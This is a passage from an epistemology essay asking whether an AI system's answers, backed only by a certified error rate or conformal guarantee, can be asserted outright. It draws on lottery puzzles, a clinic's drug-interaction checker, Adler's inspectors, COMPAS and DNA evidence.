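The developer therefore never has to choose between two equally well-supported models that disagree widely about many questions. If two models disagree by enough, and often enough, to matter, the developer can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them.

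This improves on arguing about which group is the right one, but it is of limited help to the patient. The procedure allows some disagreements to remain, and her question may be among them. Models that agree can also both be wrong. In the example with 1,000 answers, two models could both estimate a 1% chance of error for every question, and both would be wrong about the hard questions until somebody checked that group separately.

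Small error rates also make the amount of data a problem. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases are enough for two fairly accurate models to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, but a 5-point tolerance is too coarse to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 5%. For agreement to within half a point on 99.5% of cases, the same formula gives about 34 million cases, even if both models start with a squared error of only .01. The formula leaves out constant factors and describes a worst case, so the real number could be quite different, but it shows how quickly the requirement grows.

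### When users ask different questions

The developer's 1% also depends on users asking the same mix of questions as the calibration set contains. In the earlier example, the system was wrong on about 0.1% of easy questions and 9% of hard ones. If half of the users' questions are hard instead of a tenth, the error rate becomes

.5 × 0.11% + .5 × 9% ≈ 4.6%.

This can happen without any change in the system or the correct answers. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) prove a related point about the thresholds. Even when two populations have exactly the same relation between questions and answers, conformal prediction can produce different sets for the same question because the mix of other questions differs. They conclude that the guarantee certifies performance in the original population and that nobody should apply it to a new one as if it were a fact about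 each question.

Group guarantees are more robust. If the error rate is at most 1% among easy questions and at most 1% among hard ones, it is at most 1% in any mixture of the two. But the hard questions must still be similar to the ones the system was tested on. A system tested on hard questions about adults may do worse on hard questions about children.

A developer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by reweighting the calibration cases, much as Noh and colleagues did with their harder medical questions. Reweighting doesn't help if the correct answers have changed. For example, doctors may discover that two drugs interact after the developer has labelled the pair "safe". The calibration data would then still support the old answer, however the developer weighted them.

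A guarantee that fails in this way can still leave the user with something useful. Jessica Hullman (2024) describes an experiment in which people labelled images with help from an AI system, whose prediction sets were supposed to contain the correct label 95% of the time. The researchers generated altered images that were unlike those in the calibration set. Across all of these, the sets contained the correct label somewhat more than 80% of the time, while the model's single best guess was correct 43% of the time. People labelled altered images slightly more accurately with the prediction sets than with the model's top guesses, even though the sets had become very large. However, for the images that people actually saw, the sets did contain the correct label 95% of the time, so the experiment didn't test how people fare when the stated guarantee is false.

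Hullman also notes that developers often can't recalibrate as they go, because they don't find out the correct answers straight away. Steele and Colyvan's worry about courts relying on a single statistical model applies here, since the whole guarantee may depend on one assumption about future users. To test that assumption, the developer has to label answers to the new users' questions as right or wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is still at most 1%, the developer needs at least 299 labelled answers with no errors. A separate guarantee for elderly patients needs at least 299 error-free answers to their questions alone.

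## Whether an answer backed only by an error rate may be asserted

A developer can find out how often a system errs without finding out why its other answers are right. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether each patient takes a dangerous combination of drugs, and 1% of its patients do. A testing firm has certified two systems, each with an error rate of 1%. The checker reads the patient's record, and would answer differently if the record listed different drugs. The constant system answers "No" every time. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

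| | Checker | Constant system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combination, answer "Yes" | 90 | 0 |
| Dangerous combination, answer "No" | 10 | 100 |
| No dangerous combination, answer "Yes" | 90 | 0 |
| No dangerous combination, answer "No" | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could tell from the certificates which system was which. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, makes the same point about a disease that affects 2% of patients. Any model that rarely diagnoses the disease will usually be right, even if its answers are almost unrelated to who is ill. He compares believing such a model to blaming the Blue Bus Company because of its market share.

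Conformal prediction would not expose the constant system either. If a model gives every patient a .99 probability of "No", with 999 calibration cases and a target of 98%, the prediction set will almost always be "No" alone for every patient, and the guarantee will hold. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a less extreme example from real legal data. The prediction sets met their coverage targets with every method of combining evidence that the researchers tried. With two of the methods, single answers were right about 85% of the time at a target of 90%. With another, Dempster–Shafer, about three-quarters of the single answers were wrong. The guarantee still held because this method seldom gave a single answer and its other sets were large.

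The clinic's two systems also differ in how often a "No" is wrong. The checker's "No" is wrong in 10 of 9,820 cases, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% for the constant system. This difference would disappear if the constant system were used at a second clinic, where only one patient in 1,000 takes a dangerous combination. Its "No" there would be about as likely to be true as the checker's "No" at the first clinic. But a patient who received it would still seem to know no more about her own case than a lottery ticket holder knows from the odds.

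### Applying the accounts of knowledge and evidence

Ann takes two drugs that are safe together, and both systems correctly answer "No". If she had been taking a dangerous combination, the checker would most probably have answered "Yes", since it catches 90 out of 100 such combinations, but the constant system would still have answered "No". Ann's belief is therefore sensitive if she relies on the checker and insensitive if she relies on the constant system.

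Sensitivity can't be all she needs, though. Suppose Ben gets a "Yes" from the checker. If he hadn't been taking a dangerous combination, the checker would most probably have answered "No", as it does for 99% of patients who aren't taking one. So his belief is sensitive too, yet half of the checker's "Yes" answers are false. Nobody should tell Ben flatly that he is taking a dangerous combination, even though the checker's error rate is 1%.

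Surprisingly, a belief based on the constant system's answer can be safe. If Ann has taken the same two drugs for years, and no doctor was likely to prescribe her anything else, then she doesn't take a dangerous combination in any close world. Her belief is therefore safe, although the system made no use of her record. The result is even more awkward when the question is whether two particular drugs are dangerous together, because their chemistry is the same in every close world, so any true answer would be safe.

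A defender of safety can reply that the method must also give true answers in other cases that could easily have come up. The constant system then fails, because some of the clinic's other patients take dangerous combinations. Whether the checker passes depends on which combinations it misses. If they all involve rare drugs quite unlike Ann's, its answer to her may be safe, but the clinic can't learn this from the 1% figure.

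On Smith's account, the constant system's answer has no normic support. If a "No" turns out to be false, there is nothing to explain, because the patient is one of the 1%. If the checker looks up each pair of drugs in a list of known interactions, a false "No" would need an explanation, such as a missing entry or a misspelled name. But if the checker is a neural network that has learned which records tend to belong to patients in danger, a false "No" might mean only that a dangerous record happened to resemble the harmless ones. Smith and Di Bello disagree about whether such a coincidence counts as an explanation, so reading the record may not be enough for normic support.

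In terms of relevant alternatives, the constant system's "No" doesn't rule out any possibility, because Ann would have received it whatever drugs she took. The checker's "No" rules out the possibilities in which her record lists a dangerous combination that the checker would catch. It leaves open dangerous combinations that the checker misses and those involving drugs that her record omits. A doctor who knows that patients often buy herbal remedies without telling anyone probably shouldn't ignore the possibility of unrecorded drugs.

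A system can also read the record and respond to the wrong part of it. Vandenburgh describes a model that developers trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different collections. The model learned to use incidental differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Its answer changes with the image, but catching Covid-19 doesn't change the space above a patient's shoulders. If the checker had learned to rely on the length of the record, for example, its answers could be as insensitive as the constant system's.

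### DeRose's newspaper lottery

An error rate doesn't always prevent a person from making a flat assertion, even when she knows that one of the possible sources is certain to be wrong. DeRose imagines a newspaper that adopts a new way of checking and printing sports scores. It prevents most of the usual mistakes, but in one copy of each edition it swaps the winner and loser of every game. The newspaper prints more than a million copies, and the distributors can't easily tell which is the bad one, so they send it out with the rest.

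You know all this, and your copy reports that the Bulls won. DeRose thinks that if somebody asks whether they won, you can say "Yes, they did", just as you could before the newspaper became more accurate. He would be shocked if people began to hedge because of the improvement. But you don't seem to know that *your copy isn't the bad one*, and you can't flatly say so, just as with "my ticket has lost".

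DeRose's explanation is that if the Bulls had lost, your copy would have reported a loss and you wouldn't believe that they had won, whereas if your copy had been the bad one, you would still have believed that it wasn't. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, objects that among worlds where the Bulls lost, one where you hold the bad copy may be just as similar to ours as one where you hold a good copy, and with the bad copy you would still believe that they had won. The objection works if your belief must change in *every* similar world where the Bulls lost, but not if, as Enoch and colleagues suggest, it is enough that you would *most probably* have believed something else, since all but one in a million copies would have reported the loss.

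"My paper's accurate" is harder to classify. DeRose says we waver about it, partly because "my paper" can mean the newspaper or the copy in your hands. You can know from years of reading the newspaper that it is accurate, without knowing that your copy isn't the bad one. "This system is accurate" is ambiguous in the same way. The certificate supports it as a claim about the system, but not as a claim that this answer is right.

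The checker's "No" is like the report that the Bulls won. Ann can distinguish "I'm not taking a dangerous combination" from "this isn't one of the checker's mistakes", and the checker gives her a reason to believe the former beyond the odds against a mistake. The constant system gives her no such reason. Her only ground for believing either that she isn't taking a dangerous combination or that the system hasn't made a mistake about her is that few patients take one. The system is like a newspaper that always prints that the favourite won, without waiting for the game. Even if favourites won 99% of the time, a reader who knew about this practice couldn't say "Yes, they won."

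The comparison doesn't completely solve Ann's problem. If she knows that she isn't taking a dangerous combination, she can deduce from the checker's "No" that it hasn't made a mistake about her. That raises Hawthorne's safari puzzle again, with the same possible responses.

### When the patient has nothing but the certificate

Now suppose that Ann sees only the word "No" and a certificate of a 1% error rate, and does not know which system produced the answer. If she thought the two systems equally likely beforehand, the answer hardly helps her decide between them. The checker answers "No" for 98.2% of patients and the constant system does so for all of them, so the probability that the checker produced the answer falls only from .5 to about .495.

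The accounts now disagree about Ann. Sensitivity and safety depend on how the answer actually came about, so if it came from the checker, she could know that she isn't taking a dangerous combination, even though she can't tell which system produced it. Normic support depends on her evidence. If she has only the certificate and the "No", the answer could be false without anything having gone wrong, because it could have come from the constant system. Her belief then has no normic support, whichever system produced the answer.

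DeRose's basketball fan may not know how reporters collect scores either, but she knows what a newspaper is, and that it prints a score because of what happened in the game. Ann has no comparable background knowledge, and the wording of the answer won't supply it. Magnus (2025) points out in *On trusting chatbots* that a person's writing like a physicist is some reason to think she knows physics, but that chatbots have broken this connection between style and expertise.

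The difference also shows in replies to the usual challenge to an assertion, "How do you know?" If Ann tells her husband that her drugs are safe together and he asks this, "The system checked my record" is a good answer, at least if it's true. "It came from something that is right 99% of the time" sounds more like what Bruce's friend would say after telling him that his ticket had lost. If the knowledge norm is correct and knowledge depends on how the answer came about, Ann may satisfy the norm without being able to tell that she does. But she would be taking a chance on satisfying it, and she can notice that.

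### Adler's inspectors

Adler uses a case much like the two systems to argue against the idea that knowledge or justification is a matter of having a high ratio of true beliefs. In a factory, exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. An idle inspector stamps each widget "OK" without looking at it and is right 999 times in 1,000. A careful inspector tests every widget with a well-designed detector, but human error and random noise make her wrong three times in 1,000. The idle inspector offers to bet on the widgets they disagree about, and with these figures he would win about three bets in four.

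The careful inspector can know that a good widget is good and can say so without qualification, but the idle inspector can do neither. Adler says that if the idle inspector tried to say so, the manager would tell him he means that he is *almost sure*. So the inspector who has knowledge has the lower ratio of true beliefs.

A reliabilist could insist that the idle inspector knows too. Adler reports that Stewart Cohen accepts something like this, at least when nobody has mentioned the defect rate. Adler finds this view incredible because he thinks nobody can know in advance that a ticket in a large, fair lottery will lose, however low the standard for knowledge.

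The reliabilist could also ask why it matters that the idle inspector sometimes errs, when the careful one errs more often. Adler answers that the idle inspector's method guarantees a mistake in every thousand widgets, whereas the careful inspector could get a whole batch right, but this doesn't seem to be the reason. Suppose each widget independently has a one in a thousand chance of being defective. A batch of a thousand then has a 37% chance of having no defects, so the idle inspector could also get a whole batch right, yet he still wouldn't know that any particular widget was good. DeRose's newspaper lottery creates the opposite problem for Adler, because one reader is guaranteed to be wrong about the Bulls, but the others still seem to know.

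The reliabilist has a better reply, which is to consider the "OK" stamps separately. Of a million widgets, the careful inspector wrongly passes about 3 and wrongly rejects about 2,997. Her "OK" is therefore wrong only about three times in a million, compared with once in a thousand for the idle inspector. Adler does a similar calculation for a third inspector, who combines the detector's reading with the defect rate, but denies that it helps. He thinks the question is still whether the inspector may treat the examination as settling the matter or must keep allowing for some chance of error.

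The calculation answers Adler's example as he describes it, but the example is easy to repair. If the idle inspector moves to a factory where one widget in ten million is defective, his "OK" stamps become more reliable than those of the careful inspector at the old factory, but he still doesn't seem to know that any particular widget is good.

Finally, the reliabilist could require a method to have a good record among defective widgets as well as among widgets in general. The idle inspector and the constant system would both fail this test. The requirement is sensible, but a reliabilist who adopts it concedes much of Adler's point, because knowledge would no longer depend only on the proportion of true beliefs that the method produces.

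### Software outputs as statistical evidence

Philosophers of law have discussed real systems that raise the same question. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence that a judge had imposed partly because a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. COMPAS bases its ratings on a person's criminal record and an interview, using general correlations between such features and reoffending. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence. The court accepted that the score described people with a similar history rather than Loomis himself, but upheld the sentence because the judge also had other information.

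Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, apply Smith's account to software that scores a person's risk of reoffending. If a man with a high score doesn't reoffend, nothing needs explaining, because some people with high scores don't. By contrast, if a mother testifies that her son has been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the police for years, and he then stops committing crimes, we would want to know why. They conclude that a court shouldn't base a severe sentence on the score alone.

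The contrast is less clear than it looks, since the mother's evidence predicts a crime only because people on downward spirals tend to commit crimes. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, makes a similar point about bail. A judge who considers a defendant's job, drug use and manner in court relies on generalizations, as a program does, and the judge's may never have been tested. COMPAS is also a poor example of a reliable system that fails to give knowledge, because it is right only about 65% of the time, according to Schmidt and colleagues. Even if a high probability is enough to justify an assertion, its users shouldn't flatly say that anyone will reoffend.

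DNA software provides a much higher probability. Martell Chubbs was arrested in 2012 for a 1977 murder after a laboratory matched his DNA to a sample from the scene. The laboratory estimated that one in 10,000 unrelated Black people would match. A program called TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental one. Schmidt and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the program was right and that the culprit could have been any of about 800,000 Black men then in California. On those assumptions, the probability that Chubbs left the sample is more than 99.9999999%.

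They argue that such a match can give normic support because the best explanation of it is that Chubbs left the DNA. Otherwise, a stranger left it and Chubbs has the same profile by an enormous coincidence. They don't extend this to weaker matches, because they think that if the probability were only 95%, a coincidental match would explain the evidence about as well. So on their argument, normic support depends on how improbable the coincidence is, and they decline to say how improbable it has to be.

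The probability also depends greatly on whose figure a court uses. On the first laboratory's estimate, about 80 of the 800,000 men would match by chance, so without other evidence the probability that Chubbs left the sample would be only about 1%. Schmidt and colleagues set this discrepancy aside but note that the companies usually keep their methods secret, which makes it hard for a defendant to challenge a figure.

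The constant system's "No" clearly fails the test, because the system is designed to say "No" whatever Ann takes, and that design explains the answer. The checker's "No" is a closer case. The absence of a dangerous combination is a good explanation for it, but the checker misses one dangerous combination in ten, so a miss would hardly be an enormous coincidence.

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, argues more generally against using purely statistical predictions to decide who gets a loan, a medical examination or a visit from a social worker. In outline, his argument is:

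1. What entitles a person to the resource is having some property, such as an eye disease, not being likely to have it.
2. A decision-maker should therefore be justified in believing that the person has the property.
3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify such a belief.
4. So nobody should allocate resources on purely statistical evidence alone.

Holm's idea of purely statistical evidence is very broad. One of his examples is a system that examines pictures of diabetic patients' retinas and decides who should see a specialist. He counts its output as purely statistical because a score of 2 out of 10 means that 2 in 10 patients with similar pictures have the disease. By that standard, the checker's answers are probably statistical too. But the disease causes the retina to look different, so the picture is individualized evidence by Thomson's test, and a good system's answer would be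 sensitive. Holm cites lack of sensitivity as one reason why statistics don't justify belief, so that reason doesn't apply to this example.

Holm finds it hard to accept that a country without enough eye doctors should do without the system. He therefore treats his argument as giving a reason against relying on statistics, but one that other reasons can outweigh. A clinic could also send a patient home for a year without telling him that he doesn't have the disease, and it certainly shouldn't tell him that if the score is 2 out of 10.

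Chiao replies to this line of thought that evidence can track the truth over many cases, even if it can't do so in each one. He uses two measures from medical testing, the share of positive cases that a test catches (which doctors call "sensitivity", though not in the philosophers' sense) and the share of negative cases that it clears. A rule that convicts everyone in the prison yard catches all 99 attackers but doesn't clear the one innocent man. The constant system clears every patient who is safe but catches none who are in danger. The checker catches 90% of positive cases and clears 99% of negative ones. The two measures can therefore distinguish the constant system from the checker when a single error rate can't.

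These measures depend on whom we count. If the police had also suspected the 9,900 people in the nearby town, the same rule about the prison yard would clear 9,900 of 9,901 innocent people and appear highly accurate. Chiao accepts that clearing people whom nobody really suspected doesn't make a rule acceptable. The proper comparison depends on what the investigators already knew, so the reference class problem arises again. His reply concerns whether courts have reason to use accurate tools, and he takes no firm position on whether knowledge requires sensitivity. Someone could therefore agree with him about the tools and still insist on saying "probably" when asserting the answer.

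He also says that a language model's answers don't result from its standing in the right causal relation to the facts. When asked who first walked on the moon, a model produces "Neil Armstrong" because those words are likely to come next. But if someone else had walked on the moon first, the model's training texts would have named that person, and the model most probably would have too. An answer can therefore depend on word statistics and still be sensitive. Answers about well-known drug interactions may also be sensitive, though this is less likely for rare interactions that few people have written about.

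### Recent work on AI answers and the norms of assertion

Zheng, Cao and colleagues observe that work on language models and speech acts has mostly been philosophical, and about whether models can assert anything at all. In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), they tested twelve models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models tended to reject these sentences when someone sincerely asserted them, but accepted them 40 to 53 percentage points more often on average when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

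The researchers also asked the models what a speaker could say in various situations. When her evidence supported a claim she disbelieved, the models had her deny it. This fits a rule that one should assert what one believes rather than what one's evidence supports. But the models didn't apply the same rule consistently when they judged what other speakers meant, and their written reasoning often relied on what they had learned about the paradox. So the experiment is weak evidence about the standard, if any, that a model's own answers to medical questions meet.

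*The Polite Liar* proposes that the force of a system's statement should match the evidence behind it. In one of its examples, a system tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data. If 99% of such packages do arrive on Tuesday, the statement is well calibrated, but the customer will naturally assume that somebody has located her package. "Packages like yours nearly always arrive on Tuesday" would match the evidence better.

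According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), assertion is speech that is supposed to pass on knowledge. The constant system has no knowledge of Ann's drugs to pass on, however good its record. The checker might help her acquire some, but the same paper says that only a cooperative speaker can assert anything, and the checker may not be one. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses Ernest Sosa's related distinction between performances that succeed through competence and those that are merely accurate. It argues that language models can give accurate answers without the competence, for example when they choose the right action but explain it wrongly.

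Butlin and Viebahn think that a speaker must be open to sanction to make an assertion. An error-rate guarantee makes sanction harder to arrange. A person who says something false is normally expected to take it back. But if one of the checker's patients complains about a false "No", the developer can reply that the certificate guaranteed a 1% error rate and that the rate has held. Her false answer doesn't breach the guarantee, which covers the checker's overall error rate rather than any particular answer.

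### What one may say instead

The developer can assert the error rate itself. A developer who has found no errors in 299 randomly chosen answers would very probably have found some if the true rate were above 1%. So although both beliefs rest on statistics, the developer's belief that the rate is at most 1% is sensitive, unlike the ticket holder's belief that she has lost.

The claim that *next year's* patients will get wrong answers at most 1% of the time is more doubtful. It isn't sensitive, because this year's test results would have been the same even if next year's patients were going to have more complicated prescriptions. Unless the developer has another reason to expect similar patients, they should add "if our patients stay much the same".

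A single error rate for a general chatbot may not make sense. Magnus argues that how often a chatbot is right depends on the topic, the wording of the question and the version, and that companies keep changing the versions. A certificate avoids some of these difficulties by naming one version and one kind of question, but it no longer applies when either changes.

A clinic can add "probably", as a ticket holder can, but a 1% error rate doesn't always justify even that. The clinic can say "probably" with Ann's "No", but Ben's "Yes" has only a one-half probability of being correct, so the clinic should say something like "You may be taking a dangerous combination, and a pharmacist should check."

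Another option is to assert a whole prediction set. If the set for two drugs contains "safe" and "caution", a system could print "These drugs are either safe together or need caution". This flatly denies that the combination is dangerous, even though it sounds modest. If only 1% of the drug pairs people ask about are dangerous, a version of the constant system could give this answer to every question, and its sets would contain the correct label 99% of the time.

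*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out that the guarantee for such a set is only an average, so "A or B" can be a lottery proposition just as "A" can. Sometimes a person knows "A or B" without knowing which is true. For example, a pharmacist may remember that the leaflet had no warning of danger but forget whether it advised caution. She knows "A or B" because she read the leaflet.

Reporting what the system did is often more useful. The checker's developer can verify "I found no interaction between these two drugs in the 2026 list" for each answer, and the patient can judge how much to rely on it. Such a report resembles "The paper says the Bulls won." The constant system couldn't truthfully give one about Ann.

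### The view that a low error rate is enough

Some philosophers would allow flat answers from both systems. If Hill and Schechter are right that people can know from the odds that a ticket will lose, Ann can know from the constant system, or even from the clinic's figures alone, that she isn't taking a dangerous combination. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right that people may assert what they believe, she doesn't need to know this to assert it.

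There is also a practical argument. In a thought experiment that Holm discusses, Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts people only on evidence that satisfies epistemologists, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second. A patient might likewise say that she wants a true answer and doesn't mind whether it amounts to knowledge.

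But few patients would choose the constant system over the checker, although their error rates are equal. A supporter of error rates can explain this without mentioning knowledge, because some errors are worse than others. For every 10,000 patients, the checker misses 10 dangerous combinations and raises 90 false alarms, while the constant system misses 100 dangerous combinations. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the checker's weighted total is 10 × 100 + 90, or 1,090, and the constant system's is 100 × 100, or 10,000. On this view, the mistake was to count all errors equally, and a certificate that weighted them properly would have shown a difference between the systems.

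This is a good reason for the clinic to buy the checker. It doesn't explain why a "No" from the constant system at the second clinic seems worse than a "No" from the checker at the first, since each is false only about one time in a thousand. Vandenburgh explains this by saying that we need knowledge before we can stop inquiring. A supporter of error rates can fairly reply that a further check is worth equally little to both patients, because they face the same small risk.

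The patient can still complain that the clinic misled her. She took "No" to mean that the clinic had checked something in her record, much as Bert thought Alfred knew more than the number of tickets. A supporter of error rates can accept the complaint and recommend that the clinic tell everyone how it gets its answers. A nurse might then say, "You're not taking anything dangerous, hardly anyone here is." That sounds about as natural as Jerry's remark to Dan that he isn't going to win the lottery. But Dan already knew everything Jerry knew about his ticket, whereas the clinic has the patient's record and could look at it.
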